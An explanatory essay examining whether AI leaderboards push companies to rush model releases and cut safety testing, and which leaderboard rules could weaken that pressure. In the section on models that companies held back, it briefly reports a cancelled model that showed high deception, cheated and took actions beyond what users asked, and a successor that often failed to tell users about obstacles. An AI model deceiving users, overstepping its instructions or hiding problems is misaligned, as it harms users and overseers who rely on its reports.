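OpenAI has reportedly shortened its safety tests. It spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements before it released GPT-4 in 2023. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that staff and outside testers had recently had only days to evaluate the company's new models. The newspaper's sources blamed pressure to release quickly and stay ahead of competitors. That pressure includes much more than competition over rankings.

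The Washington Post had reported a similar problem with GPT-4o in July 2024, saying that OpenAI had squeezed the safety tests into about a week to meet a launch date in May. GPT-4o had done very well in anonymous testing on Arena, so OpenAI had reason to expect a high rank. But it launched the model one day before Google's annual developer conference. The conference explains the date better than the ranking does, because the ranking would also have been available a week later.

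Some of the fall in testing time may be reasonable. GPT-4 was a big step beyond earlier models, and a company that releases a small update every few weeks can reuse tests. Knowing which tests a company had planned and then dropped would be more informative than knowing how long testing took.

### A study of early releases on Hugging Face

Nobody has measured how leaderboards affect the timing of frontier launches, but *Racing to Release* (Liu, Kang and Yang, 2026) examines a related question on Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models. When a company publishes an open-weight model there, other developers publish adapted versions. The paper examines whether developers who publish sooner get more recognition.

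They took the 100 most downloaded base models from each month of 2024 and followed the adapted versions that appeared within a year. After removing entries that were probably spam or automated, they had 66,935 adapted models based on 805 originals. They then estimated how the number of "likes" an adapted model received depended on four things:

- the number of days between the base model's release and the adapted one's
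- how many other adaptations of the same base model came out that week
- how often people had downloaded the adapted model
- how often people had downloaded the base model

A model released 30 days later had about 3% fewer likes, other things being equal (the coefficient was −0.0011 per day on a logarithmic scale). Models had about 4.5% fewer likes when twice as many competing models came out in the same week. Liu and colleagues also analysed each month's base models separately and found a negative coefficient for delay in 11 of the 12 months and for the number of competing releases in 10.

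A loss of 3% for a month's delay is small, and it may reflect less time to collect likes rather than a benefit of releasing quickly. Liu and colleagues counted likes on a single day, 3 February 2026, and compared models whose originals came out in the same month, so an adapted model released 30 days later had about 30 fewer days to collect likes. The study can't properly separate these two explanations, although controlling for downloads may remove some of the difference.

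Liu and colleagues acknowledge that likes measure popularity, and they had no data on safety or technical quality. They also didn't observe whether developers had cut their work short. Adapting someone else's model costs far less than building a frontier model, and Hugging Face's likes don't rank models by ability. At most, the study suggests that early releases get more attention on a crowded website.

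Liu and colleagues borrowed their approach from Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein's research on structural biology, which offers better evidence that races reduce quality. Hill and Stein found that scientists competing to determine promising protein structures finished faster and produced structures that were less accurate by objective measures. Those scientists hurried to publish first without a leaderboard, which is a reason to expect AI companies to race without one too.

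### Money, customers and computing power

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier AI companies and four used to. The interviews covered AI systems that could do AI research, including whether companies would release them. Of the 20 researchers who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep such models for internal use and a fifth expected a public release. The others thought it would depend on the company or on governments.

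These were the reasons that came up in the interviews, with the number of interviews in which each appeared:

| Reasons to release | Interviews | Reasons to keep internal | Interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need for revenue and investment | 10 | Keeping an advantage over competitors | 12 |
| Government intervention | 7 | Limited computing power | 10 |
| Business model and culture | 6 | Security and preventing copying | 6 |
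| Value of use in specialised fields | 4 | | |
| Secrets would leak anyway | 3 | | |

Neither list includes leaderboards. The closest item is a culture of boasting about capabilities, which some participants thought would push companies towards openness. A startup founder made the financial argument most directly, saying that AI companies "need to raise another $20 billion every year" and must therefore show growing revenue.

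This is only modest evidence against the importance of rankings. The researchers were discussing whether to release a future kind of model at all, when it would be unusually valuable to keep. Someone who thinks that choice depends on money could still believe that a leaderboard affects which week a company picks for an ordinary launch. The sample also wasn't random, as only 25 of the 182 people invited took part.

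Recent launches fit the financial explanation well. In late September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic released five models in about a week, and Last Week in AI (2026) identifies price and safeguards as their main selling points. Claude Opus 5.5 cost 40% less than Opus 5, and OpenAI advertised GPT-6.1 Sol as nearly as good as GPT-6 Astra for less money. A company that launches a model nearly as good as one it already sells isn't trying to take first place, so competition for customers can explain these releases but leaderboards that rank models only by ability can't explain them.

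Ahmed Abbasi, a professor at the University of Notre Dame, gave a similar explanation for the September launches. He said developers were competing for customers' budgets, and each kept reminding customers that it was improving as fast as the others. OpenAI and Anthropic were also preparing to sell shares to the public, at valuations close to $1 trillion each.

OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, the same week as Anthropic's listing. 钛媒体's *从“交卷”到“交差”，大模型撞上“发布膨胀”*, a Chinese commentary, argues that OpenAI hurried more because of its finances than because of rankings. OpenAI had lost $10.9 billion from operations in the third quarter, and at the launch it stressed that the model cost only $2.89 per task. The commentary infers OpenAI's motive from the timing and has no inside source, but advertising a saving on running costs does more to reassure investors than to win votes on Arena.

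Limited computing power usually slows releases, because a company that lacks the capacity to serve a new model has to delay the launch or limit access. OpenAI spread GPT-6 Astra's release over several days while it added capacity, and Moonshot had to stop taking new subscribers soon after launching Kimi K3. A company can also have a model ready but need to wait for chips, so it may launch soon after a competitor only because the chips arrived.

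These explanations partly overlap with leaderboard pressure. If customers or investors choose companies by their rank, some of the pressure to raise money or win business becomes pressure to rank well. But share prices showed little sign of following ranks after Kimi K3's launch, and most of the commercial pressure would remain without public leaderboards.

### Models that companies held back

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what users had asked without checking with them (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

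OpenAI probably gave up a high rank when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) describes the model as an expected major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, which had shared first place on the Artificial Analysis index that month. OpenAI reworked the model for about a month and released it as GPT-6.2 Astra, according to 钛媒体. It entered the index in second place because Anthropic had by then released Claude Fable 5.2. Accepting the delay despite a good chance of first place is consistent with OpenAI caring more about serious safety problems than about its rank.

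OpenAI's cancelled launch is the best evidence against a strong version of the claim, in which companies release whatever will put them first. It is weaker evidence about smaller effects. OpenAI cancelled the launch because its tests had already found problems, whereas the worry about hurried releases is that a company will stop testing before it finds them. The replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, also had known problems. On one test of long tasks, it failed to tell the user about an obstacle 22.28% of the time, compared with 11.09% for its predecessor.

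Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos and OpenAI did not release its mathematics model, though each might have earned a rank on Arena. These decisions are further evidence against rankings having a strong effect on release dates. The Wall Street Journal reported GPT-6.1 Astra's cancellation before OpenAI confirmed it, and companies may have shelved other models without the public finding out.

Claude Fable 5.2 raises a different problem for the claim. It ranked seventh or eighth on Arena's text table, below Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, so it did not improve the company's best rank there. But it led the web development table and the Artificial Analysis index. The launch is therefore good evidence that Anthropic doesn't need to lead the best-known table to release a model, but it doesn't show that the company ignores rankings altogether.

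### Data that would isolate the effect of a ranking

Companies' own records would be the most direct evidence. They would need to show each model's planned launch date, every change to that date and the reason for it, and the safety tests planned and completed. Researchers could then see whether dates moved after a company lost a top rank, and whether the company dropped any tests as a result. The records would also have to show whether the company was reacting to the lost rank or to the competing product that caused it, since both usually arrive on the same day.

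Close results could separate the effect of rank from the effect of model quality. Suppose one new model finishes one point above a competitor's top-ranked model, and another finishes one point below it. The two new models are about equally good, and luck in the votes largely decides which one takes first place. If the competitor releases its next model sooner in the first case than in the second, the difference is probably due to rank.

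Unfortunately, this would need many close results. Suppose the time to a company's next release varies with a standard deviation of 30 days. An 80% chance of detecting an effect of a given size would then take about this many cases on each side:

| Effect on the next release | Cases needed on each side |
|---|---|
| 30 days earlier | 16 |
| 14 days earlier | 72 |
| 7 days earlier | 288 |

If Arena's leaders have lasted about 35 days on average since mid-2023, the text table has had only around 35 changes of leader, and many of those weren't close. Its public history might show release dates shifting by a month, but not by a week. GPT-5.2's release date probably moved by less than two weeks, so shifts of that size could be common without showing up in the rankings. Category tables would add cases, though companies may care less about them.

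Arena has better data from its private tests. It knows when each company received a score for an unreleased model and when the company launched that model. Researchers could compare models that scored just above the current leader with those that scored just below. If the first group launched noticeably sooner, the likely reason would be the prospect of first place, because the two groups would be almost equally good. For this comparison, Arena would have to share confidential results or do the analysis itself.

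Changes to an index offer another test because they can lower a company's rank without any competitor launching a model, as happened to Moonshot in October 2026. Researchers could check whether companies that drop this way bring their next releases forward more than companies whose ranks stay the same. One revision affects too few companies to give a clear answer, but Artificial Analysis revises its index often, so the number of cases should grow quickly. A complication is that a company may also learn about real weaknesses from the new tests.

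## Leaderboard rules that could weaken the pressure

Leaderboard operators could change their rules without waiting for better evidence on how much rankings speed up releases. The table lists rules that might weaken each source of pressure and shows which ones operators had adopted by late November 2026.

| Source of pressure | Possible rule | Who would have to adopt it | Adopted? |
|---|---|---|---|
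| Tiny gaps look like wins and losses | Tiers or rank intervals in place of single ranks | Leaderboards and news outlets | Partly: Arena prints a range beside each rank |
| A lucky variant looks ready to launch | Publishing all private scores, or capping variants | Arena | No |
| Near-copies get extra chances to win | Developers rank their own models first | Arena and developers | No |
| An early launch brings an early rank | Fixed update dates, a waiting period or a required safety report | The main leaderboards, preferably together | No |
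| One score becomes the target | Separate rankings by task, cost and safety | Leaderboards | Yes, at Arena and elsewhere |

### Tiers in place of single ranks

Xu and colleagues want leaderboards to publish rank intervals and tiers beside the raw ranking. Similar tiers on Arena's text table from late November 2026 would put at least the first seven models in one tier, since any of them could plausibly be third. That week's news would have reported a tie between Google, Meta and Anthropic, and Meta would not have lost third place to a model 2 points ahead.

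Larger tests are not a practical alternative. Luck inflates the top SWE-bench Verified score by 0.9 percentage points, and reducing that to 0.1 would take 81 times as many tasks, or about 40,500.

Tiers would ease the pressure on a company already in the top tier, because a competitor's small improvement wouldn't push it out. But they would hide some real differences, such as Gemini 4 Carbon's small lead over Claude Fable 5.2 in chat. A company just below the top tier would still have a reason to hurry, and the operator's method would determine where the cutoff falls.

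Arena may have increased the pressure in November 2025, when it stopped giving tied models the same rank. Arena said the change made the rankings easier to interpret and more accurate about uncertainty, but headlines can report a model's rank without the uncertainty. Comparing launches before and after the change would not reliably show whether unique ranks add pressure, because Google released Gemini 3 four days later and set off a scramble at OpenAI for reasons unrelated to the change.

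### Limits on private testing

Singh and colleagues recommend that Arena publish the scores of all private variants. Readers could then discount a company's best score if they saw that it had tried 27 variants. But if Arena published the scores immediately, competitors would learn about a strong model weeks before its launch and might rush out their own. Publishing them on launch day would avoid that. Arena should also keep these scores out of the ranking itself, since Fleisig and colleagues found that extra entries can change the order of other models even on a leaderboard run in good faith.

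Their other proposal, a cap of about three variants at a time, would make a false lead less likely. If every variant is really 10 points worse than the current leader and gets 1,000 votes, the chance that at least one appears to lead falls from over 99% with 27 variants to about 45% with three. With three variants and 4,000 votes each, it is about 10%. A cap would restore much of a company's reason to keep working on a model that isn't good enough yet, especially if Arena also required more votes. A company could get around the cap by testing three variants in each of nine rounds, so limiting the total per release would work better.

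In its FAQ, Arena defends private testing by saying that AI companies already try many versions in private, and that its site lets the public take part. If private testing were capped, some of it would probably move to paid reviewers or other voting sites. Those would be worse for companies in one respect, because votes collected elsewhere don't count towards an Arena score. Arena would also lose revenue, which may be the larger obstacle to a cap.

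Having developers rank their own models has better theoretical support than most of these ideas. Hays and colleagues prove that their rule limits how much a company can gain by entering copies of a model, and that quadrupling the votes per pair of models would halve that limit. ICML, a machine learning conference, has used a related method in which authors rank their own submissions to help correct noisy review scores.

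But the proof applies only when every entry is public, so it doesn't cover a company that tests 27 variants and releases one. Arena could extend the idea by requiring the company to choose its preferred variant before it sees any votes. Only that variant's private votes would count in the public ranking, and any other variant would start from zero. This would remove the inflation from choosing the luckiest variant, though a company could still use the votes to decide when to launch.

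### Rules that act on the launch date

The remaining rules would affect the reward for speed more directly, but no leaderboard seems to have tried them on frontier models, so the case for them rests on reasoning.

#### Fixed update dates

If Arena updated its rankings once a month or once a quarter instead of continuously, a company could often spend two more weeks on testing without delaying its rank. The table assumes that the model could be ready on any day between updates, and that a leading model is overtaken after 35 days on average. The last column shows how many of the models that would have entered in first place still do after the extra two weeks.

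| Updates | Chance that 14 more days of testing miss the next update | Delay in listing if they do | First-place debuts that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | – | 14 days | 67% |
| Monthly | 47% | 30 days | 73% |
| Quarterly | 15% | 91 days | 86% |

The average delay in listing is 14 days in every row. With fixed update dates, most companies could wait without being listed any later, but the rest would be listed much later. A company whose tests would finish three days after a quarterly update would be under more pressure than it is now, and several companies might cut their tests short in the same week. Monthly updates would cause this problem for little benefit, so fixed dates are worth considering only with long gaps between updates, and the leaderboard would then often be out of date.

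The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades companies twice a year, shows how quickly such a ranking goes out of date. For the July 2026 edition, the institute used evidence up to 3 June and chose companies partly from Arena's rankings on 11 April. DeepSeek released its V4 model too late for it to affect that choice.

#### A waiting period

If Arena listed every model 30 days after its release, the delay would keep Arena ranks out of launch announcements, where they bring the most publicity. It wouldn't remove the reward for speed, because a company that launched a week earlier would still get its rank a week earlier.

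A better version would start the 30 days when the company submits its final model, before public release. The company could then use that time for safety tests without losing its place in the queue. Arena could build on its early-release option, which already commits a company to releasing the model it tested. The rule would need an exception for safety fixes, because a company would have a reason not to look for flaws if fixing one restarted the 30 days.

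#### A required safety report

If Arena had required a safety report before listing a model, Google would have had to publish its Gemini 2.5 Pro report about three weeks sooner or wait for its first place. Such a rule is probably the most direct way for a leaderboard to reward testing, because a company would get no rank until it had reported its safety tests.

According to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, only four of 30 leading AI agents had formal safety and evaluation documents about the agent itself, although their developers shared plenty about what the agents could do. A strict rule requiring such documents might lead developers to publish more of them, or it might leave Arena's agent table nearly empty.

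Large companies would find the rule easier to meet. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve that had published general safety policies by December 2025 (*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 2025). A university group with an open-weight model may have nobody to write such a document. Companies could also publish reports with little in them, and a voting site is poorly placed to judge their quality. Arena could ask for facts that are easy to check, such as which tests the company ran, on which version, and how many days outside testers had. Those facts would at least show whether a company had cut its testing from months to days.

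### Rankings by task, cost and safety

Arena has done the most to give developers more than one target. According to its *Product Changelog*, it added a ranking that takes factual accuracy into account in July 2026, then added cost per task in August and an Alignment Index in October. The factuality ranking should make it harder for a model to rise through a pleasant style alone.

Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) recommends three models. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score in late November, but its median task cost $33.11 and took an hour. Arena suggests Gemini 4 Carbon for daily work, at $2.17 a task, and GPT-6.1 Terra for simpler jobs, at $0.22. It also lists the 15 entries, from seven developers, that no cheaper entry beats. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra isn't on that list because Gemini 4 Neon scores higher and costs less.

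This gives customers better information, but it also gives more companies a top spot to compete for. Arena's menu had 20 separate tables that month, not counting the categories inside them. If a new model had a 5% chance of leading each table and the results were independent, it would have a 64% chance of leading at least one. The true chance is lower because the same models tend to do well on related tables. There are many more rankings outside Arena. For example, an April 2026 newsletter by Mikhail Doroshenko lists Xiaomi's MiMo V2 Pro as the leader on a test of how often a model changes its verdict when two answers swap places.

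Companies seem to value having the best model of a particular kind. Hays and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's open-weight models from August 2025, which were clearly weaker than its closed ones but could compete with other open-weight models. More leaderboard tables could therefore lead to more releases. But each first place should be worth less if the same amount of attention is spread over 20 winners. If one table ranks models by price, a company can also win it with a small, cheap model, which is probably less dangerous to release in a hurry than its most capable one.

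Companies can still train for the measures a leaderboard adds. In October 2026 Arena's own researchers trained an image model on 5 million Arena votes combined with written criteria, and it reached second place on the live leaderboard. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) reviewed about 100 studies and found that competition often puts record scores ahead of wider social concerns. A safety score could suffer in the same way once companies advertise it.

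#### Ranking models on safety

Several organisations now rank models on safety. Arena's Alignment Index checks 27 models for unauthorised actions, false attribution and false claims of finished work, across 90,000 sessions of real agent work. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, ranks four leading models by how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, has a dashboard that compares models' safety separately from their abilities.

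The blogger fargento proposes in *The missing column* that developers put such results in their launch tables. An outside tester would have to choose the test, because otherwise each company would pick one on which it did well.

A company may also be able to raise its rank on a safety leaderboard by releasing a newer model, since Arena reports that alignment is improving from one generation of models to the next. Eriksson and colleagues cite research showing that scores on many safety benchmarks rise with general ability, which lets companies present gains in ability as progress on safety. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) tested 24 models in 904 scenarios and found that one general factor explained much of the variation across different kinds of behaviour. This makes a single alignment score more reasonable, but also makes it important to check that the score doesn't mostly measure ability.

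Another limit is that Arena's index relies on sessions with real users, so it can be used to penalise a company for a careless launch but not to warn anyone beforehand.

### Whether safety rankings have changed companies

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, publishes the best-known ranking of companies' safety practices. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies using 37 indicators in six areas. These are the overall grades from that edition and the previous one.

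| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C |
| Meta | D | D+ |
| Z.ai (Zhipu AI) | D | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− |
| xAI | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F |
| Mistral | – | F |

One company improved, four got worse and three stayed the same. The new edition added indicators on serious incidents and military use, so some of the falls may reflect a harder test. Still, one would expect more companies to improve if they were competing hard for a better grade.

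The clearest sign of influence is that companies have answered the institute's questions. *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments* (Cumming, 2025) announced that five companies had taken part in the institute's survey for the first time, which gave the public new information. The number was still five in 2026, but xAI had stopped answering the surveys.

Meta rose from sixth place to fourth after publishing a more detailed safety framework. The Future of Life Institute notes that five companies, including Meta, published or updated frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe. Sixteen companies had also promised governments at a 2024 summit in Seoul to write such policies. So Meta may have had reasons other than a better grade. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) found only one full whistleblowing policy,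 OpenAI's, which the company had published only after news reports about its restrictive terms.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which ranks developers by how much they disclose, looked more promising at first. Its average score rose from 37 to 58 between 2023 and 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), as one would expect if companies wanted to look better in the second edition. In 2025 it fell to 40. The average can also change because the index covers different companies or raises its standards, but any effect of the ranking on disclosure doesn't seem to have lasted.

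The most important evidence for release pressure is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous limits. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Anthropic still came first in the institute's safety index after weakening its pledge. A company can lead a safety ranking by being less bad than the others, so the institute's letter grades are more useful than its ranking. News coverage may also reduce what companies gain from ranking first. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) has a headline about the industry's retreat rather than the company in first place.

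A company that does badly in one safety ranking can often find another where it does better. xAI failed the July index, but in October Arena named its Grok 4.7 among the highest-scoring models for alignment, a result xAI will presumably advertise. Both results could be right, since the index grades the company's practices and Arena grades the model's behaviour in use.

### If only one leaderboard changes its rules

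The strongest objection to the rules about timing is that a company that can't get an Arena rank on launch day can publish its own scores or quote Artificial Analysis, which often has a result ready. Self-reported scores would fill some of the gap, but they carry less weight than outside rankings, which is probably why Google put an outside ranking near the top of its Gemini 4 Carbon announcement. If every major leaderboard delayed its results, companies would have no such ranking to quote on launch day, but a delay at Arena alone would mostly send them to Artificial Analysis.

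The operators have little reason to agree on such a delay. They compete for readers, who want to know about new models immediately, and they both sell services to AI developers. A government or a group of large customers could ask for common rules, though neither seems to have done so.

Delays would also hurt buyers and small developers. Customers choosing a model in its first month would have to rely on the developer's claims and their own tests. Moonshot could show within a day that Kimi K3 was close to the frontier because an outside organisation had ranked it. An unknown company needs an outside ranking more than Google does, since Google can reach customers through its own products. As a compromise, a leaderboard could publish the score and its margin of error immediately but hold back the rank for a month, although journalists could still work out the order from the scores.

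These drawbacks don't apply equally to every rule. Tiers can appear beside the full scores, so buyers would lose no information. A cap of three private variants would help small developers, who seldom have 27 versions to test. Arena could adopt both rules on its own, and a company that left in protest would have to explain why it needed to test more than three variants.
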